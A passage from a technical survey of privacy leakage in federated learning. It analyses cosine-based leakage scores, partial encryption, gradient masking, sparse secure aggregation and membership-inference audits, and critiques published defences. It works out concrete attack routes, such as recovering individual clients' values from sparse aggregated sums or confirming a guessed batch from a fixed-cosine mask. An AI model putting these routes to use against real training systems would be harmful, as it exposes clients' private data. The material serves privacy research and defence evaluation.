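$$\cos(x,y) \approx \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d}}, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sigma} .$$

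Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the update divided by the standard deviation of the noise along any one direction. If s is much smaller than √d, the formula simplifies to s ≈ cos × √d. With d = 1,000,000, a cosine of 0.01 means s is about 10, and a cosine of 0.001 means s is about 1.

An attacker who has a candidate update x and wants to know whether the client sent it can measure the message along the direction of x:

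$$T = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert x\rVert} .$$

T follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at s if the client sent x and at 0 if the client sent only noise. The attacker answers "sent" when T is above s/2. This answer is wrong about once in 3.5 million attempts for s = 10, and 31% of the time for s = 1. To decide whether the client sent x or some other update x′, the attacker applies the same calculation to the difference x − x′.

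| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Correct answers | Cosine, d = 10,000 | Cosine, d = 1,000,000 | Cosine, d = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A cosine of 0.01 is fairly reassuring for a model with 10,000 weights but a near-certain sign of leakage for one with a million. The noise spreads over all d directions, which makes y very long and lowers the cosine. But the attacker measures only one direction, where the noise is no larger in a big model than in a small one.

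Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, use this effect to measure privacy. They prove that the distribution of the cosine between a random direction and any independent vector approaches a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1/√d, as the number of dimensions d grows. Their word-prediction model had 4.1 million weights, so a cosine that arises by chance is typically about 0.0005, and one of 0.005 would be ten standard deviations from 0. They add artificial clients with random updates to the training and look for cosines that are small but well above chance.

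Zhao and colleagues describe a membership attack based on the finding that gradients of different examples in large networks are almost perpendicular, like independent random vectors, so a small positive cosine stands out.

The signal-to-noise ratio s is the same quantity as μ in Gaussian differential privacy, so it can be converted to ε. Andrew and colleagues report that when each client's vector has length at most 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 4.22, or s = 0.24. For ε = 3, s is 0.65. By the same conversion, s = 1 corresponds to ε of about 4.9 and s = 10 to about 97.

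A measured cosine is a poor check on a privacy guarantee. With a million weights, the average cosine is 0.00024 at ε = 1 and 0.001 at ε = 4.9. But the cosine of a single message varies by about 0.001 around its average because of the term $\langle x,n\rangle$, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish the two guarantees.

An attacker without a candidate learns much less. If s = 10 and x has a million entries, a typical entry is a hundredth the size of the noise added to it, so the attacker can't read the entries from the message. An attacker with candidates can combine measurements from several rounds. If the attacker has the right candidate in each of 100 rounds, and each round has s = 1 and fresh noise, adding the 100 measurements gives a combined s of 10.

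### A low score with a complete leak

The conversion from cosine to s assumes independent noise. For other masks, the same score can mean something else entirely.

Suppose a model has 10,000,000 weights, all entries of the client's update are equal in size, and the mask replaces all but k of them with zero. Write $x_S$ for what remains. The inner product of x and $x_S$ is $\lVert x_S\rVert^2$, so

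$$\cos(x, x_S) = \frac{\lVert x_S\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} .$$

A mask on an update of 10,000,000 entries might leave only the gradient of one first-layer neuron that receives a 32 × 32 colour photo. That gradient has 3,073 entries, 3,072 for the weights and one for the bias. If these entries are of typical size for the update, the cosine similarity between the masked and full updates is √(3,073/10,000,000) ≈ 0.018. Although the mask hides 99.97% of the update, dividing the weight entries by the bias entry returns the photo exactly if only one image in the batch activated the neuron.

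Independent noise with the same cosine would make s about 55 in a model of this size, so the attacker could confirm a candidate update with near certainty. But every entry would be less than a fiftieth the size of its noise, so the division would return meaningless values.

A mask can also lower the cosine to near 0 without hiding anything. If a client reverses the order of its update's entries, or multiplies the update by a rotation that the server knows, the cosine with the original will normally be close to 0, but the server can undo the change and recover the update. Flipping every sign gives a cosine of −1 and also hides nothing.

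Scores that measure the size of a distortion also miss whether an attacker can remove it. In *Theoretically Principled Federated Learning for Balancing Privacy and Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate a leakage score that falls linearly as the distortion gets longer. If nobody checked the score's assumptions, adding a long, publicly known vector would produce a very low leakage score, even though anyone could subtract it. They state that the score applies to one kind of attack and guarantees nothing against others.

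A secret rotation hides some information about an update, but less than the cosine between the original and rotated updates suggests. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) proposes that clients agree on a random rotation or permutation and apply it to their updates before sending them, which the paper calls encryption. The server can still average the updates, and the clients undo the rotation afterwards. But a shared rotation doesn't change the lengths of the updates or the cosines between them.

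The method uses those cosines to sort clients into groups with similar data. In one test without the rotation, 20 clients held handwritten digits, and each of four groups had a different pair of labels swapped. About 20 examples per client were enough to separate the groups correctly. The rotation would not change that result, so the server would still learn which clients have similar data. A single client that colludes with the server also reveals the rotation that all clients share.

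Scoring one message at a time misses leaks that appear only when two messages are combined. If a client reuses a mask, for example, the server can cancel it by subtracting one message from the other, even though each message may have a cosine near zero with its gradient. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports mask reuse in ShieldFL, a scheme that compares encrypted updates to reject harmful ones. ShieldFL masks a client's gradient and the previous round's aggregate with the same noise, so anyone who learns one of them can calculate the other.

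### A high score with little leakage

High scores also mislead because all clients train the same model on the same task, so their updates partly point in the same direction.

Suppose client i's update is $x_i = c + e_i$. The part c is common to all clients and has length 3. The part $e_i$ belongs to client i alone, has length 1 and is perpendicular to c and to every other client's part. Compare two messages:

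- The message c has a cosine of 3/√10 = 0.95 with client 1's update. It has the same cosine with the update of a client who never took part, so it reveals nothing particular to client 1.
- The message $e_1$ has a cosine of only 1/√10 = 0.32 with client 1's update. It has a cosine of 0 with every other client's update, and it reveals everything particular to client 1.

A score therefore needs a baseline. The simplest is the similarity between the message y and updates of clients who didn't take part, calculated from the same model in the same round:

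$$\Delta = \cos(y, x_i) - \text{average of } \cos(y, x_k) \text{ over non-participants } k .$$

Δ is 0 for the first message above and 0.32 for the second. Attackers already calibrate this way. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that calculates the cosine between a candidate's gradient and a client's update, and sets the threshold for "member" using data the client is known not to have trained on.

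The choice of baseline determines what counts as a leak. If the non-participants are hospitals with the same scanner as the victim, the scanner's contribution to the update becomes part of c and drops out of Δ. If they are hospitals with other scanners, that contribution counts as a leak. An evaluator concerned about property inference should use hospitals with other scanners.

Baselines can also show that an attack never worked. In *GCA*, Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system for detecting unusual records in which clients send compressed codes of some of their records instead of model updates. They compared how well a server could recover the clients' records from these codes and from ordinary FedAvg models. They measured success by the excess cosine, which is the similarity between a client's record and the attack's output minus the similarity between that record and ordinary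 records held out of training. They also divided the attack's MSE by the MSE of the held-out records, so a ratio above 1 means the attack did worse than those records would.

| Data | Excess cosine, FedAvg | Excess cosine, GCA | MSE ratio, FedAvg | MSE ratio, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who drop out | −0.007 | −0.563 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| US incomes | −0.098 | −0.702 | 1.30 | 2.22 |

On these two datasets, the attack on FedAvg found little or nothing that ordinary records didn't already contain, and the attack on Park and colleagues' system did even worse. Park and colleagues present the larger gap for their system as stronger protection, but a difference between two failed attacks is very weak evidence about privacy. This would have been hard to notice without the baseline.

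*Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) uses a similar baseline for images. Its score compares the leak with that from a template image, and the paper treats any value below zero as negligible leakage. The template is a sensible reference point, but a negative value applies only to the attack that produced it.

### What a failed attack establishes

Write X for the client's data, Y for the message and Z for whatever an attack makes of the message. Since the attack sees the data only through the message, the data processing inequality gives

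$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y) .$$

A successful attack proves that the message contains at least as much information as the attack extracted. A failed attack extracts little, but this doesn't limit how much information the message contains. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS score the attack's reconstruction, Z. A poor score may mean that the message contains little information, that the search got stuck, or that the attacker didn't allow for the mask.

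Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, illustrate the problem. Their clients add noise only to the fine detail of the 10% of filters in each convolutional layer that matter most for classification. They ran two existing attacks on ten images per dataset. For CIFAR-10, this noise lowered the average PSNR from 14.6 to 9.9 for one attack and from 20.4 to 11.2 for the other. They concluded that the method sufficiently protects private data.

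A plain grey rectangle would score about 12 on these photos, so both attacks recovered almost nothing. But neither was designed for this mask. An attacker who knows the method could try to match only the nine tenths of the filters without noise, which Wang and Su did not test. On slightly larger photos, one of the attacks reached only 12.2 even without a mask, so its failure against the mask there is almost no evidence that the mask works.

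*Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage* (2024) chooses the strength of its defence from attack results, scored by the SSIM between original and leaked images. A setting chosen this way is only as reliable as the attack used to choose it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) had already recovered images from several kinds of altered gradients by searching for a smaller version of each image, which leaves fewer unknowns.

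Averages also hide failures. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes an absurd defence that outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. This fully reveals that person's membership and protects everyone else. The usual test runs a membership attack on the whole dataset and reports the share of members it detects at a given false-alarm rate. With 50,000 records, the absurd defence raises that share by at most 0.002 percentage points, so it passes the test, and it looks even safer as the dataset grows.

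Aerni and colleagues then re-examined five published defences for trained image classifiers. They adapted the attack to each defence and measured its success only on planted records that resembled the most vulnerable real ones. They found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation had. None of the five defences did better than ordinary training with clipping and a little noise, tuned to a similar accuracy. That noise was too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee. These tests were on finished models, but the reasoning applies equally to masked updates.

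Stronger attacks also give more useful estimates of ε. An attack's false alarms and misses imply a minimum value of ε, and a proof gives a maximum, so the true value is between them. *CANIFE* (2022) designs artificial examples that are as easy as possible to detect. On a set of short text messages, its estimate of ε for a single round was 4.5 times lower than the proved maximum. The attack may have been too weak, or the proof may have assumed an attacker with more knowledge than this one had, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

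How much an attacker can learn depends on what it sees as well as on its skill. In one of Andrew and colleagues' training runs, the proved ε was 100. They estimated an ε of 89 for an attacker who saw the model's change in every round, and 1.2 for one who saw only the final model. They warn that these estimates do not bound the worst case, and that a low value is evidence only about their particular attack.

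Publishing a score can leak private data, because the score is calculated from that data. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) examines companies' synthetic datasets, which imitate real records and come with scores of how closely they resemble the originals. An attacker who could query the scores and knew all but one attribute of a person's record recovered the missing attribute every time, using only as many queries as the attribute had possible values.

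## Masks that hide only part of an update

Secure aggregation hides every entry of every update. Some lower-overhead schemes encrypt, delete or blur only certain entries, and others replace the uniform random masks with simpler ones. Under these schemes, the server receives values that still depend on one client's data, and the client's privacy depends on what the server can learn from them.

### Encrypting selected weights

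Homomorphic encryption lets the server add numbers it can't read, but it makes messages much longer. Hu and Li found in *MASKCRYPT* (2024) that full encryption increased a ResNet-18 update from 42.7 to 872 megabytes, and an update of DistilGPT2, a small language model, from 466 megabytes to more than 10 gigabytes. With their system, MaskCrypt, clients encrypt only a chosen share of the weights and send the rest unencrypted. Encrypting 20% of ResNet-18's weights reduces the update to 210 megabytes.

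The choice of which weights to encrypt is based on a guess that a server that can't read a weight's new value will use the last value it saw. Each client estimates how much this substitution would raise the loss on its own data by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient, then ranks the weights by the result. All clients have to encrypt the same positions because the encryption packs many numbers into one block that the server can't take apart. They send their ranked lists to the server, which takes positions from each list in turn until it has enough.

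Hu and Li tested membership inference on the patched model, which combines the new weights the server could read with old weights in place of the encrypted ones. Encrypting a selected 5% of the weights reduced the attack's accuracy to about 50%, or chance level, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For shopping and hospital records, 25% had to be encrypted. Encrypting the same number of random weights gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the patched model still recognised 92% of a client's training photos when the client encrypted a random 5% of the weights, but only 18% when it encrypted the selected 5%.

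These tests show that the patched model works badly, but they don't measure how much the visible weights reveal. For DistilGPT2, Hu and Li measured the patched model's perplexity on the clients' training text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. It was 102 when clients encrypted all the weights and 191 when they encrypted 20%. If perplexity measured leakage, a server would learn less when it can read 80% of the weights than when it can read none.

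A server can avoid the problem by leaving the encrypted positions out. If V is the set of visible positions, gradient matching becomes

$$\min_{u',\,y'} \;\sum_{j \in V} \big(\nabla \ell(\theta; u', y')_j - x_{i,j}\big)^2 .$$

Hu and Li describe no attack of this kind. The server can also recover inputs by division when some entries are hidden. In the earlier example of a single neuron, the client sent the weight gradient (0.4, 1.8, 1.0) and the bias gradient 2. If the client encrypts the 1.8, the server can still recover the other two inputs, 0.2 and 0.5. If it encrypts the bias gradient instead, the server sees three numbers proportional to the inputs. Proportions are enough for the shopping records because each record has 600 yes-or-no entries, and the non-zero ones are the products the customer bought. This calculation needs an update from a single gradient step, whereas Hu and Li's clients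 made five passes over their data.

The server also receives more information than the tested attacker used. In every round, the clients decrypt the average of the encrypted weights and return it to the server. The server can then substitute this current average, which includes the client's own contribution, for a client's encrypted weights. The ranked lists may also leak information. In a language model with one input per word, the top of the list would point to words the user typed.

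Hu and Li claim that a client's encrypted weights stay confidential even if the server colludes with all but two of the N clients in a round. Their proof assumes that only the client's own key can decrypt them. In the protocol, however, each client holds the key to 1/N of the encrypted positions in every client's update. With 20 clients, 18 colluding clients could read 90% of the weights that an honest client encrypted.

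### Dropping coordinates

Instead of encrypting some entries of its update, a client can replace them with zeros, either choosing them at random or keeping only the largest entries. Unlike random positions, the positions of the largest entries reveal information about the data.

An update with most of its entries deleted can still give the server more equations than unknowns. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so a client that drops 90% of the entries still sends 1.1 million. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 photos has 49,152 pixel values, which leaves the server with about 23 equations for every unknown. A search may still fail to find the solution, but its failure is weak evidence of protection. This undermines random gradient masking, the 2024 method mentioned earlier, which uses failed attacks to set the share of dropped entries. Membership inference needs no search, since the server can compare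 a candidate's gradient with the update at the visible positions, which have no noise.

### Noise in chosen places

In TIP (Wang and Su, February 2026), clients add noise to only a tenth of the filters in each convolutional layer. Each client chooses these filters by running Grad-CAM on one example per class. Grad-CAM scores how much each filter's output contributes to a prediction.

Wang and Su take the noise level from a standard formula for differential privacy with ε = 5, then divide it by the number of layers that receive noise. The formula gives a guarantee only if the noise covers every entry that depends on the client's data. Nine tenths of the filters receive no noise, so their signal-to-noise ratio s is infinite. After a single gradient step, a server with a candidate batch could compute those filters' gradients on it and check whether they match the update exactly.

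Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, spread the noise over the whole update but control its direction. In their method, NODE, the client draws a random vector, removes the part that is parallel to its gradient g, and rescales what remains to a unit vector n. It sends

$$y = g + \lVert g\rVert \tan(\vartheta)\, n, \qquad n \perp g, \qquad \cos(g, y) = \cos\vartheta .$$

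The cosine between y and the gradient is fixed at 0.2 or 0.1. Because the noise is perpendicular to the gradient, a small step along y still lowers the loss. The noise shrinks with the gradient, so it doesn't swamp the gradient late in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.3% with a cosine of 0.1, compared with 91.2% without a defence.

The fixed cosine also lets a server that can guess the client's batch confirm its guess. The true gradient has a cosine with y of exactly 0.1, apart from rounding, and a nearly correct guess gives a different value. In a model of 11.2 million weights, an unrelated gradient has a cosine with y of about 0, give or take 0.0003.

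Ren and Zhang state that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise of a comparable size. Their proof uses the total length of the noise as the noise in each entry, which overstates the per-entry noise by a factor of √d, about 3,300 here. The claim would fail even without this error, because testing whether the cosine is exactly 0.1 always distinguishes two datasets with different gradients. No ε therefore satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

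Ren and Zhang also examined Censor (2025), which was meant to send a gradient exactly perpendicular to the true one. They report that an error in the method left a positive cosine between the two gradients, and that training may no longer work once the error is corrected. They prove that a perpendicular step can't reduce a convex loss.

### Stronger attacks on the same masks

Newer defences have failed against stronger attacks, much as altered gradients did against Yue and colleagues' attack in 2022. Ren and Zhang ran five attacks on seven kinds of defence, using a ResNet-18 and batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photos. Three of the attacks date from 2019 and 2020. A fourth, CI-Net (2023), searches over the weights of a network that generates the images instead of searching over the pixels. The table gives average SSIM, which is 1 for a perfect copy:

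| Defence | Best of the three older attacks | CI-Net | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.99 | 91.2% |
| Keep only the largest 10% of entries | 0.04 | 0.85 | 89.7% |
| DGP (another form of pruning) | 0.03 | 0.81 | 89.5% |
| Outpost | 0.04 | 0.94 | 61.7% |
| Soteria (masks the last layer's gradient) | 0.27 | 0.41 | 89.2% |
| Gradient Dropout | 0.17 | 0.16 | 87.8% |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 90.3% |
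| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 89.3% |

DGP offers the best protection against the older attacks and Gradient Dropout some of the worst, but CI-Net reverses this order. On chest X-rays, the older attacks scored no more than 0.04 against Soteria, while CI-Net scored 0.96, about the same as with no defence. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the network used smooth sigmoid activations and clients took one local step. CI-Net was also much weaker on ImageNet, where it scored 0.65 without a defence and 0.11 against pruning.

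CI-Net is a general attack that doesn't use knowledge of how any of these masks work, so an attack adapted to a mask could recover more than CI-Net's scores suggest. That applies to NODE as well. Ren and Zhang's theory of safety also doesn't account for adapted attacks. It measures how far an image must be from the original if its gradient equals the masked message, but an attacker who knows the mask has no reason to look for such an image. For example, reversing the sign of every entry would do well by this measure but hide nothing, because an attacker who knew the mask could undo it.

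### Keeping part of the model at home

In November 2026, Guo, Huang and colleagues proposed another defence, HyperFL++, in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. It splits each client's network into a feature extractor and a classifier. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the extractor's weights from a short vector private to the client. Clients send only the hypernetwork's parameters and keep the vector and the classifier to themselves.

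They argue that the server would have to search for the data and for thousands of unknown extractor weights at once, which is practically impossible. The chain rule weakens this argument. Suppose the hypernetwork's hidden layer outputs k numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and its last layer has rows $h_1, \dots, h_k$, which the server knows. Then the extractor's weights and the gradient that the client shares are

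$$\theta = \sum_{r=1}^{k} a_r h_r, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_r} = a_r\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} .$$

Each row $r$ of the shared gradient is the extractor's gradient scaled by a number $a_r$. The ratios between rows reveal these numbers up to a common factor, so the server is missing one number instead of thousands. HyperFL++ compresses each row into two shorter ones, so the server receives only combinations of the extractor's gradient entries. This hides more, but the extractor's weights still depend on only k unknown numbers. The private classifier is still an obstacle for the attacker.

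The evidence for the defence comes from running Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack on single images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average PSNR fell from 16.2 with FedAvg to 8.3 with HyperFL++, about the same as with strong noise. The HyperFL++ model was also usually more accurate than FedAvg's. Given the CI-Net results, the failure of a 2020 attack is weak evidence for the defence, especially since this attack ignores the structure of the shared gradient.

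### Cancelling masks made of real numbers

The masks in secure aggregation are whole numbers that wrap around at a limit. *SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, 2026) skips the conversion to whole numbers. Its five clients, electric cars or charging stations, train a model to forecast charging demand. Each pair of clients still derives a cancelling mask from a shared seed, but the mask's numbers are drawn from a bell curve. Each message is a real number plus noise of limited size, so an unusually high message makes a high true value slightly more likely.

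Rashid and colleagues argue from the ratio between the length of a client's weights and the length of its mask. The mask has a standard deviation of 1,000 per entry and the weighted model entries are about 0.002, so the ratio is 2 × 10⁻⁶. This ratio is nearly the same thing as a cosine, so multiplying it by √d gives s. The model has 46,860 weights, so

$$s \approx 2\times 10^{-6} \times \sqrt{46{,}860} \approx 0.0004 .$$

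An attacker choosing between two candidates would be right 50.01% of the time, so the conclusion holds. The server already knows the previous global model, so the part it has to detect is even smaller. The mask would keep s below 1 for models of up to about 250 billion weights.

The argument would fail for a smaller mask with a standard deviation of 0.1. That mask would still be 50 times the size of the weights, but s would be 4.3 and the attacker would be right 98% of the time. Rashid and colleagues also report that the correlation between the true data and the reconstruction from Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack fell from 0.69 to 0.09. The value of s is much stronger evidence because it covers every attack on a single message.

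Three other features of the system matter more than the size of the mask:

- Clients exchange seeds once, and the equation for the mask contains no round number. If the software restarts the random generator in each round, the masks repeat, and subtracting two of a client's messages reveals exactly how its weighted model changed.
- Before training, each client sends the server a normalised frequency profile of its average charging data, without a mask. Rashid and colleagues say that this preserves strict privacy because it contains no individual records. It still tells the server which clients have similar charging patterns.
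- Large masks cost precision. Numbers near 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can change a typical weighted entry by a percent or two. Rashid and colleagues describe the masked training as bit-identical to unmasked training, yet on the car data the forecast error was 2.28 with masks and 2.36 without. Separate training runs could also explain that gap.

*Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by Jaramillo-Velez, Rajput and colleagues (2025), explains why some leakage is unavoidable with real-valued masks. Perfect hiding needs a mask whose distribution stays the same when an update shifts it. No probability distribution on the whole number line has this property, but the uniform distribution on a circle does. Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues therefore divide each entry of the update by a constant L and work modulo 1, so that 0.9 + 0.3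 = 0.2.

Suppose three clients hold 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, with L = 3. Dividing by L gives 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. If the pair masks are 0.62 for clients 1 and 2, 0.81 for clients 1 and 3, and 0.27 for clients 2 and 3, the messages are 0.53, 0.45 and 0.22. They add up to 0.2 modulo 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.6, the true sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the client's entry. In the paper, L must be at least the number of clients times the largest possible entry. If sums can be negative, L needs to be more than twice that, or the server can't tell a scaled sum of −0.2 from one of 0.8.

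The paper's theorem is too strong in stating that all the messages together contain no information about a client's update, because the messages determine the sum, which can be informative. The proof shows only that each individual message is uniform. The correct guarantee is the one for ordinary secure aggregation, under which the messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues measure accuracy by the cosine similarity between the securely aggregated model and the ordinary one. The similarity was 1.000 for the circle method in every test with a large enough L, but it fell to 0.87 for a whole-number version with a modulus of 2³¹ − 1 on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients. The DisAgg paper reported negligible loss with a similar modulus, so the difference may lie in how each group scaled and rounded the entries. The circle method requires every client to stay connected, so it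 suits hospitals better than phones.

### Sparse updates under secure aggregation

To save bandwidth, clients using secure aggregation can send only some coordinates of their updates. Each client masks the entries it selects and tells the server their positions so the server can line them up. *Secure Gradient Aggregation With Sparsification for Resource-Limited Federated Learning* (Sami and Güler, 2024) shows that these positions can undo the protection.

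Clients usually save up what they don't send. If a client's gradient stays the same from round to round and it last sent a given entry three rounds ago, it now sends three times the entry's value. The server knows the positions, so it knows these multiples. Suppose three clients hold the values a, b and c at one position. Clients 1 and 2 send it in round 1, clients 2 and 3 in round 2, and clients 1 and 3 in round 3. The server learns only the sums:

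$$a + b = 8, \qquad b + 2c = 9, \qquad 2a + c = 8 .$$

The only solution is a = 3, b = 5 and c = 2. Secure aggregation worked correctly in every round, but the server still has each client's value. By repeating this for every position, the server gets each client's full gradient and can apply gradient inversion to it. Sami and Güler recovered recognisable training images even though clients sent only 1% of their entries per round.

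The main objection is that the gradients have to stay the same for many rounds. A client that sends a random 1% of its entries needs about 300 rounds to send 95% of them at least once. The server therefore has to freeze the model for hundreds of rounds, which clients could notice by comparing one round's model with the next. Clients that train on a different batch each round would also add errors to the equations. Sami and Güler point out that a model close to convergence hardly changes anyway, and they still class a server that freezes the model as honest-but-curious.

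Some client values leak even without a frozen model. If ten clients each choose 1% of the positions independently at random, about 96% of the positions that anyone chooses have a single sender, so the sum there is that client's own value. With 100 clients, the share is still 58%. In a ResNet-18, 1% of the weights is about 112,000 values, more than the 110,592 pixel values in 36 CIFAR-10 photos, so one round may give the server enough to attack.

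Sami and Güler's protocol, TinySecAgg, hides both the values in an update and their positions, and the server learns only the combined update. Clients exchange most of the random numbers the protocol needs in advance, when the network is quiet. In their experiments, TinySecAgg reduced communication by a factor of up to 22.5 compared with ordinary secure aggregation, without reducing the model's accuracy.

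## What one sum reveals about one client

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates, and its security proof says nothing about what that sum reveals. For client i, the sum consists of its own update and everyone else's:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j .$$

The other clients' updates act as noise, although nobody chose the amount. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) studies sums like this under the name "noiseless privacy". The total is exact, and the randomness of other people's data hides each person's contribution. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) adds the condition that the attacker has only imperfect knowledge of that data.

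Researchers disagree about how well a sum hides one client's update. Elkordy and colleagues found that the leak about one client is inversely proportional to the number of clients. Ngo, Östman and colleagues found in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) that the sum offers weak privacy even in a single round.

### A bound that shrinks as clients join

Suppose each client's value for one entry of the update is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The sum of N clients' values then has N times the variance of one value. The leak about client i is the mutual information between its value and the sum, which equals the entropy of the sum minus the entropy of the other clients' sum. The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the two variances are in the ratio N to N − 1, so the leak is ½ log(N/(N − 1)).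 With 1,000 clients, this is about 0.0005 nats. Leaks from independent entries add up.

Elkordy and colleagues proved a more general version for one round of FedSGD, for a server that already knows the earlier sums:

$$I\Big(x_i;\ \sum_{j} x_j\Big) \;\le\; \frac{d^*}{2}\,\log\frac{N}{N-1} \;+\; \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)\,B} .$$

Here d* is the rank of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary from example to example. It can be much smaller than d, the number of weights. For example, in a one-layer classifier with two outputs, the gradient for one output's weights is always the negative of the gradient for the other's, so d* is at most half of d.

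The first term is the formula for gradients that follow a bell curve, and it is close to d*/(2N) because log(N/(N − 1)) is about 1/N. The second term corrects for gradients that don't follow one. It shrinks as the batch size B grows, because averages over more examples are closer to a bell curve. Elkordy and colleagues don't calculate the constant C, which depends on how the gradients are distributed. Ngo and colleagues object that nobody can compute the bound without it.

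The proof needs several assumptions:

- All clients draw their data independently from the same distribution.
- After a linear change of coordinates that removes the correlations between entries, called whitening, the gradient's entries are independent. This is true of any bell curve in many dimensions. Elkordy and colleagues note that the models of training that justify the assumption exclude networks with ReLU or max-pooling, which most image networks use. A second version of the theorem replaces independence with a condition on the shape of the distribution.
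- Nobody colludes with the server. If some clients do, or drop out, N counts only the honest clients who remain.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leak in experiments. They trained a small neural network to distinguish true pairs of a client's update and the sum from mismatched pairs. The better the network does this, the higher the estimated mutual information between the update and the sum. They divided the training images among 50 clients and varied how many took part in each round.

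When clients trained a convolutional network of 82,554 weights with FedSGD on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 photos, the estimated leak fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once about 20 clients took part. On handwritten digits it fell below 2%. With about 20 clients, the leak on CIFAR-10 fell from around 12% for batches of 16 to less than 1% for batches of 256.

These percentages look small because a batch contains so much information. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 photo holds 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 holds about 45,000 bits, and 5% of that is more than 2,200 bits. Whether a particular photo was in the training data is only one bit of information.

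With FedAvg the leak was below 0.1% of the information in the client's whole dataset of 1,000 photos, but 0.1% of that is still 1,400 bits. Elkordy and colleagues point out that the leak in bits was similar for the two algorithms. More local passes over the data increased the leak, though less than proportionally. The leak still fell as more clients joined when they held different kinds of data, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

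The estimates are also weak evidence of safety, because a client needs an upper bound on the mutual information. The method approximates a lower bound, so it misses any dependence that the small network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, fails to learn.

Reconstruction got harder as more clients joined. When Elkordy and colleagues ran Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack on the sum, the PSNR of the recovered digits fell at almost the same rate as the estimated leak. As mentioned earlier, FedLeak also failed on the sum of three clients' updates.

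In another test, they added noise to the sum to meet a stated ε. With 1,000 clients, the estimated leak was 0.046% at ε = 5,000, which is practically no guarantee, and 0.034% at ε = 5. They concluded that in a large group, very little noise can give the same privacy as strong noise without the loss of accuracy. But the test may instead show that an average number of bits barely reflects the rare or targeted disclosures that ε limits.

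### Guessing which of two updates a client sent

Ngo and colleagues tested a targeted disclosure directly. They treated the sum as if it were a local differential privacy mechanism for one client, with the other clients' updates as the noise, and ran a privacy audit on it. The server is honest-but-curious and sees one sum, from the first round of FedAvg. The attack works as follows:

1. The server simulates 25,000 client updates on similar data, and calculates their mean and covariance.
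2. It searches a sample of possible updates for the two that are easiest to tell apart, given that covariance.
3. The target client sends one of these two updates, the other clients send their own, and the server receives the sum.
4. The server subtracts each candidate from the sum, and picks the one that leaves the more plausible total for the other clients, assuming that this total follows a bell curve.

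They repeated the test 5,000 times for each starting model, on two small one-layer networks. One predicts income from US census records (d = 210), and the other recognizes handwritten digits (d = 7,850). In each round, 60, 70 or 90 of the 100 clients took part.

On the income data, the server could keep false alarms and misses at about 0.5% each, and on the digits both rates were lower. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference. For the sum to satisfy local differential privacy with ε = 7, δ would have to be above 0.1. Useful guarantees need a δ far below one in a thousand. The true ε may be much higher, because 5,000 trials are too few to demonstrate an ε above about 7.2, even if the attack never fails.

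The audit used the most distinguishable pair it could find. This is the right choice for testing a worst-case guarantee, but it overstates the risk to an ordinary client. The difficulty of a pair depends on

$$s^2 = (x - x')^{\top} K_{-i}^{-1}\,(x - x') ,$$

where $K_{-i}$ is the covariance of the other clients' total. This is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, with each direction weighted by how quiet the others are in it. For two updates drawn at random from the clients' own distribution, it averages 2d*/(N − 1).

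The income model has two outputs, so d* is at most 105, and with 60 clients s² averages at most 3.6. For a typical pair, the server would then be right about 83% of the time. The audit's error rates of 0.5% correspond to an s² of about 27, so its pair was far from typical. If the gradients in the digits model vary in even 3,000 of the 7,850 directions, a typical pair has an s² of about 100, and the server is almost never wrong.

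### Why more weights make hiding harder

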